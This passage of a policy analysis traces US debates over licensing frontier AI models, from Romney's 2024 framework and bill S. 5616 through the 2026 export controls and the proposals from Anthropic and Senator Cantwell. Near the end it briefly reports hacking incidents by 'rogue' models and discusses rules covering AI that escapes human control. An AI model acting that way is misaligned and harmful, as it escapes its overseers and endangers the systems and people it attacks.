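The economist Tyler Cowen, who had taken part in the same forum as Tegmark, called May 2024 "the month that the AI safety movement died" in a Bloomberg column that also appeared in The Irish Times as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024). He wrote that the movement was strongest in March 2023, when many well-known people signed an ineffective petition to halt AI development for six months. He took the roadmap as a sign that the federal government was "more interested in accelerating AI than hindering it", and he thought this was because lawmakers would rather accept the risks of American AI than face Chinese AI without an American rival.

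Cowen also cited evidence from outside government. AI companies were competing hard and releasing better products, and stock markets were at new highs, which he would not expect if the end of the world were near. Top scientists were not publishing models of an AI catastrophe in leading journals. He concluded that nobody can make a technology completely safe in advance. He argued that people dealt with the dangers of the printing press case by case, and that AI developers should likewise build systems, offer them to users and fix problems along the way.

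The column is persuasive about the Senate's priorities in May 2024 but weaker as an argument against checks before release. Market prices are poor evidence of the risk of an unlikely disaster from which no investor could profit. Fixing problems as they appear works when the first failure is small enough to learn from, but the framework concerns models whose first serious misuse might kill a great many people. Cowen didn't discuss the framework, though he listed a California bill that would "require pre-approval for advanced systems" among the obstacles to AI development.

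He made a milder claim in his Marginal Revolution blog post *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024), writing that safety work would continue in government and industry and that only "AI safetyism" as an intellectual movement had peaked. He added that he had drafted the column before some recent controversies at OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #65*, thought such a claim had rarely been worse timed.

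### Courts or licences

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had praised the roadmap, and in June the company sent as many as 100 executives to Washington to discuss AI legislation. Roll Call reported that before the trip Chris Padilla, IBM's vice president for government affairs, told reporters that the government should hold developers and users legally liable for the harm they cause, "basically, through the courts", instead of licensing models. He also recalled that a colleague, Christina Montgomery, had told one of Schumer's briefings that AI was not an existential risk and that the country did not need a licensing regime. Padilla was discussing licensing in general, and the report does not quote him on Romney's framework.

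IBM's second argument was for openness. Padilla argued that a large community of developers can find a model's dangers better than a single company checking its own product. He and another executive compared this with Linux, the open-source operating system that runs on IBM's mainframes. IBM had a commercial interest in openness, since OpenAI and Microsoft were promoting closed models.

Liability has an advantage over licensing because no company has to wait for an official's permission. It also gives developers a reason to be careful about every kind of harm, including those a regulator has not thought of. But it works poorly for the framework's four dangers. A court can award damages only after an attack, the damage might exceed what any company could pay, and the victims would have to show which model had helped the attacker. Open models make this last problem worse, because anyone can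 modify a downloaded copy and run it where nobody is watching. The comparison with Linux is also limited, because developers can fix a flaw in an operating system by releasing a new version, but they cannot make a would-be attacker give up an old copy of a dangerous model.

Congress could adopt both licensing and liability, as the Future of Life Institute wanted. Under the strict liability it proposed, developers of the most advanced systems would have to pay for harm they caused even if they had taken reasonable care. The roadmap supports liability no more than it supports licensing. On liability, it recommends only that committees consider whether the law needs additional standards.

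The same Roll Call article printed Paul Scharre's warning against waiting for concrete harm, which in substance answers IBM, though he did not write it as a reply. The warning comes from a report that his think tank, CNAS (2024), published in March, before either the framework or the roadmap existed. Scharre gave three reasons to regulate early: AI improves faster than governments make policy, nobody can reliably predict how capable a new system will be at a given task, and models spread quickly without regulation.

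His report projected that if trends continued, developers would train the leading models of 2030 with a million times more effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more hardware, than those of early 2024. That is about twenty doublings, or roughly one every four months. At that pace, a law that took two years to pass would apply to models trained with about 64 times the effective compute of those that existed when drafting began.

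The projection is an extrapolation, and more compute does not translate directly into more danger. The argument is still a reason not to rely on the courts alone, but it does not show that a licence is the right tool, since Congress could also act early by funding better tests or requiring reports.

### Postponed, with little time left

The roadmap mostly postponed the framework's main question. Schumer's group did not argue against licensing, and it asked committees to decide when an evaluation before release should be compulsory. A committee could have taken up the framework as one answer. The senators also shared the framework's concern about weapons, but they may have got it from the executive order or their own forums, which had already raised it. In *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the proposed money for NIST would also benefit AI safety by building expertise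 the government badly needed. A licensing body would need that expertise too.

The licence and the oversight entity, however, got no support. Young already favoured voluntary standards. When Romney's group introduced its bill in December, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, listed none of the four senators who wrote the roadmap as sponsors. They had done nothing visible to help the bill, though that does not prove they opposed it.

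Postponement was also damaging because little of the congressional session remained. Frazier reported that Schumer told critics he had always meant the roadmap to inform committees, and hoped they would produce bipartisan legislation that could pass "before the end of the year". The law firm Steptoe was doubtful, and predicted in *Sen. Schumer and Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group Unveil AI Roadmap* that members would not risk carefully negotiated bills, such as the annual defence bill, by attaching major AI provisions to them.

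Romney agreed with the pessimists. He complained to Roll Call in June that the United States had taken "no regulatory action" to restrict uses of AI that could have existential or other serious consequences. He said his own proposal was unlikely to become law that year "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly in an election year. His Senate term ended in early January 2025.

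## The December 2024 bill and the licensing debate through 2026

Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, S. 5616, on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before he left the Senate. Reed, Moran and King sponsored it with him, as did Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire. According to a press release from Hassan's office, the senators based the bill on their framework. Moran added that they had received feedback from the technology industry, government and others, but the release doesn't identify who gave it or what they asked for.

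### A veto in place of a licence

Romney's framework would have required a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which does not use the word "license," would have required a developer to test the model and notify the government, and the government could then forbid the release.

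A new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would hold the power to forbid. A Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience would lead it. Eight named agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would coordinate with the office, and each would lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The senators chose Commerce from their list of candidates but kept some of the interagency model. The office could also hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules and set their pay, which might help it compete with AI companies for staff. The bill authorises $50 million for the office.

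The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. The model must also be "accessible to users in the United States", which would cover foreign models offered to Americans. The wording is awkward because a model awaiting its first release is not yet accessible to any users. A court would presumably read it to include models that a developer plans to offer in the United States.

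While training such a model, a developer would have to follow the office's standards for red-teaming, protect the model's weights under federal cybersecurity standards, and report on both. The senators dropped the framework's separate requirement to give notice before training. They also narrowed the rules for suppliers, so that sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have to check the identity of only their foreign customers. Owners of the largest data centres would have to report where the centres are and who owns them.

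Before release, the developer would run an evaluation designed by the office, which the sponsors called a "take-home test", and submit the results. The test measures how far the model raises the danger above a "baseline risk", meaning what someone could already do towards such a weapon or attack without a covered model. This sensibly discounts information that anyone can find in a library, but the baseline also includes whatever help people can get from models below the compute threshold. As those models improve, the baseline rises, and a covered model could pass because slightly smaller ones are already dangerous.

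Once the developer has given notice, the under secretary may start a review and has 90 days from accepting the notice to finish it. If the review finds that the developer has not sufficiently reduced the listed risks, the under secretary may prohibit release but must explain why. The developer can then ask for a second review and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each of these steps has its own 90-day limit, so a company that used every step could wait about nine months, not counting time spent fixing the model.

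In their press release, the sponsors compare this process to reviews by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States and promise "a presumption of approval". That phrase is not in the bill either. The default does create a presumption, since a developer that hears nothing can release its model. But once a review begins, the bill doesn't direct the under secretary to favour the developer.

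The bill also does not expressly require a developer to wait for a review to finish before releasing a model. It bans the release only if the under secretary has already prohibited the model. Regulations could add a waiting period. Without one, the review would be of little use for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once released. The bill drops the framework's tiers, which might have allowed a risky model to be released only to vetted customers.

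Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Other breaches, such as failing to report, could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. The prison term applied only to releasing a prohibited model, although FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* mentions both penalties for developers that do not comply.

### Which requests the senators met

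The senators did not add model autonomy risk, which had been MIRI's main request in May. Under the bill, the under secretary also "may not require" developers to use the evaluation to test for anything beyond chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The definition of red-teaming includes "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but only where they relate to those risks. The office would study new dangers every two years and report to Congress, which could add autonomy to the law later.

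The bill came slightly closer to meeting MIRI's request for outside audits. Developers would still run the tests themselves, but the government would write the tests and decide how to score them. It could also demand more material and check whether a developer had implemented the cybersecurity standards. A company could still test its model carelessly and report a good result, which an independent tester with access to the model might catch.

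The compute threshold stayed at 10^26. The Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, based on what models could do. This would give some weight to capabilities, as MIRI wanted, but the regulator could not lower the threshold quickly because Congress would have to pass another law to change it.

The bill fills some of the framework's other gaps. It covers radiological weapons, sets deadlines and provides for an appeal. It would also give Commerce the legal authority that Nicholas Reese had told PYMNTS the department lacked.

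The bill's treatment of fine-tuning might have alarmed small companies. It counts anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model as a developer, so a start-up that adapted a large open-weight model for its own customers could have the same duties as the company that trained it. The senators repeated their wish that new requirements should "not bar new entrants", but they included no exemption for small firms.

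### Praise for a bill with two weeks to live

The Center for AI Policy, which had criticised the roadmap for its lack of legislation, welcomed the bill. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), Jason Green-Lowe said the bill "buys us a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". He liked that it combined business-friendly features, such as the 90-day deadline, with prison terms and heavy fines. He acknowledged that the bill had come too late to pass and called it a blueprint for 2025.

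Americans for Responsible Innovation was just as pleased. Its president, Brad Carson, called the bill "a major step forward" and "a bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress", according to MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. The group's announcement described the bill as a safeguard against both misuse and "misalignment", meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The bill's text does not support the claim about misalignment, since it limits the evaluation to weapons and cyber threats.

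No company, trade association or free-market group seems to have opposed the bill by name, and FedScoop's report on its introduction quotes no critics. Opponents of licensing had little reason to fight it in the last two weeks of a Congress, so their silence is poor evidence that the softer design had persuaded them.

The bill, which proposed a federal check before frontier models were released, went to the Senate Commerce Committee and lapsed when that Congress ended in early January 2025. Romney's term ended at the same time. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, marks the bill as "now defunct". On 20 January, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

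The new administration then turned the government's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as part of the move from AI safety to AI security described in Liu's *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI "openly advocated" licensing in 2023, whereas the federal government later opposed states that tried to regulate frontier models at all.

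### Regulating companies instead of models

The most developed criticism of the threshold came in July 2025, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had since joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, argued that rules should apply to large AI companies rather than to particular models. Their main example was California's SB 1047, and the main text does not mention Romney. But SB 1047 and Romney's bill, S. 5616, both relied on a threshold of 10^26 operations, so much of the criticism applies to his bill too.

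A compute threshold makes sense if models become more capable mainly through more training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which did better than its rivals at mathematics and coding without a much larger training run. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to make the model reason before it answers, and its answers improved when it had more computing time. A far smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at the same tasks and almost certainly fell below the threshold. MIRI had warned that more efficient training would gradually weaken the threshold, and giving models more computing time to answer was a second way around it.

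Even counting the operations would be difficult. A regulator would have to decide whether to include the compute used to generate artificial training data, and whether to count part of a run twice if it fails and restarts. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a regulator could answer such questions but would struggle to keep the answers current. Companies would also have an incentive to count operations in ways that put a model just under the threshold.

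MIRI and the roadmap had both favored selecting models by their capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan saw a problem with this approach too. If a developer comes under the law by finding a dangerous capability, it has a reason not to look for one.

One proposal would apply the rules to companies that meet a certain test, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules could then cover risks that a check before release misses, including the use of powerful models inside the company, the theft of valuable methods and sabotage by staff. A spending test would also exempt start-ups, and regulators would not have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, which S. 5616 leaves unclear.

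Ball and Ramakrishnan took no position on how strict the rules should be, so they were not arguing against licensing itself. The possibilities they described range from public disclosure to the operating licences and constant inspections of nuclear power plants.

They also conceded that their approach could miss dangerous models from companies behind the frontier. That is a serious gap for the four senators' original purpose, because a model could help someone make a pathogen regardless of how much its developer spends on research. Company-based rules look better suited to risks from autonomy and internal use than to weapons, where some test of the model itself still seems necessary.

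### A voluntary scheme with export controls behind it

Approval before release became a practical question in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and some officials in the Trump administration began to favour stricter control. At the start of June the president signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". (The Center for American Progress dates it to 2 June, but Khan's chronology in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) implies 1 June.) The order set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models and stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

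The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by a liberal think tank in August, argues that the scheme was voluntary in name only. Its case rests mainly on the following weeks:

- On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access.
- On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only. The company said the government had asked it to, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news".
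- On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.
- In early August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework but did not publish it.

The think tank concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It argues that OpenAI, having just seen what happened to Anthropic, could not treat a government request as optional. This is an inference about OpenAI's motives, but a reasonable one. A company that waits for approval before launching a product is waiting for permission in the ordinary sense of the word.

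Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* similarly calls the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme", and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) noted that commentators across the political spectrum had described it that way. LawAI concluded that Congress urgently needed to write a framework, whether or not the export controls were wise.

The episode also complicates the 2024 argument about legal powers. Reese had expected Commerce to need new authority from Congress before it could oversee AI models, yet the department used export controls to end public access to two of them. The roadmap had asked committees to consider when such controls might be appropriate, but the administration acted before they answered.

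S. 5616 would have given companies more protection than they had in the summer of 2026. Under the bill, a developer would have known which risks counted and when a decision was due, and would have received an explanation and been able to appeal. The Center for American Progress wanted Congress to write similar limits, though it did not ask for the bill's revival. It wanted a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

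### The free-market case changes its emphasis

Free-market groups still opposed compulsory approval. In May, before the order, Juan Londono of the Cato Institute argued in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) that officials who wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug" were overreacting to better models. He pointed out that most frontier companies had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before launch, which he saw as an early warning system that gave the public independent checks without a licence. In 2024 the R Street coalition had praised NIST's voluntary guidance on similar grounds.

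By July the fear of political abuse had become more prominent. The Cato Institute (2026) warned that an AI version of drug approval would probably punish companies the government disliked, a particular danger when the product can produce speech. Americans for Prosperity had raised that worry in 2023 with its question about a conservative chatbot. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, compared the approach to China's algorithm registry, which began as a light requirement that applied after release and became a licensing system once regulators withheld approval. It argued that a White House that vets models in advance can extract concessions from companies whose revenue depends on the decision.

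These groups were arguing with the Trump administration, and Romney's bill had died more than a year earlier. Their objection still applies in part to the bill, because an under secretary who answers to the president could use a review to pressure a company. The bill's limit on what officials could test for would have made it harder for reviews to drift as they did in China, though a later Congress could have removed that limit.

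The Center for American Progress and Cato both feared unchecked presidential power over releases, but the Center wanted a statute with safeguards, while Cato preferred to keep testing voluntary. In October, the White House and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it a positive step in many ways, though he thought it left questions open.

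### Proposals to block unsafe models

Support for binding checks had meanwhile grown. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argued for mandatory vetting of whether frontier models are safe to release. Sexton accepted that catastrophic harm was still theoretical but wrote that the models' capabilities, especially in hacking, were already real.

Anthropic, a leading developer, also wanted the government to be able to act on test results. Its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 argued that governments would eventually need a way to stop or discourage the release of models that could cause a catastrophe (Anthropic, 2026). Two years earlier, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had called government testing before release very difficult to implement. Anthropic acknowledged that no mature system of independent evaluation existed, and proposed building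 one while developers continued to test their own models.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further on 7 October, arguing that developers should not release covered models until an independent audit confirms that they meet federal standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). In April 2024, two days after Romney's group published its framework, she had introduced a bill that relied on voluntary standards.

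| | S. 5616 | Anthropic's proposal | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that are general-purpose or designed for listed fields | Developers with models above 10^25 operations and either over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm |
| Testing | By the developer, using the government's test | By the developer, with an outside evaluator's assessment | By government and independent experts |
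| Loss of control over AI | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| What can stop a release | An under secretary's prohibition | Several options, including a ban on further releases after a violation | Failure to pass an independent audit |

Both 2026 proposals include the two protections that MIRI had requested and S. 5616 lacked: outside scrutiny and coverage of AI that escapes human control. This does not show that MIRI or Romney influenced either proposal. By 2026 there were other reasons to worry about loss of control, including what the Center for American Progress described as numerous recent hacking incidents by "rogue" models.

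Under Anthropic's plan, a company would not need the agency's permission for each release, so the plan is not licensing in the framework's sense. The agency could act if a developer skipped the required reports, or if the developer's own assessment or an outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. Suggested safeguards would bar officials from acting on their own judgement of the danger and require them to go to court. These limits are meant to address the fear of political abuse, but they make the system depend heavily on the quality of the evaluators. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the design of rules that would bind its competitors.

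Cantwell's plan is closer to a licence, since a developer would have to pass an audit before release. An auditor rather than a government official might make the final decision, and her outline leaves the details of that decision to later legislation.

Two days later, Londono (2026) accepted in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it replaced state laws with a single set of rules. He thought differing state rules would be costly and confusing. Anthropic took nearly the opposite view, that Congress should not override state laws unless it first passed a rigorous federal law. The 2024 responses to Romney barely addressed this question because few people then expected the states to get so far ahead of the federal government in regulating AI.

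After the November elections, Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) noted that members of the new Congress wanted strict AI regulation but might face a presidential veto. Londono saw an opening for a lighter law.

Romney returned to the subject on 24 November 2026 in a post on X, which KSL reported in *As US pushes to 'win' AI race* (Adams, 2026). He complained that the country had "rushed AI along without regulating safeguards in order to stay ahead of China" while selling China the chips it would need to overtake the United States. "Smells of profit, corruption and perhaps worse," he wrote. The passage KSL quoted does not mention licences or his bill.
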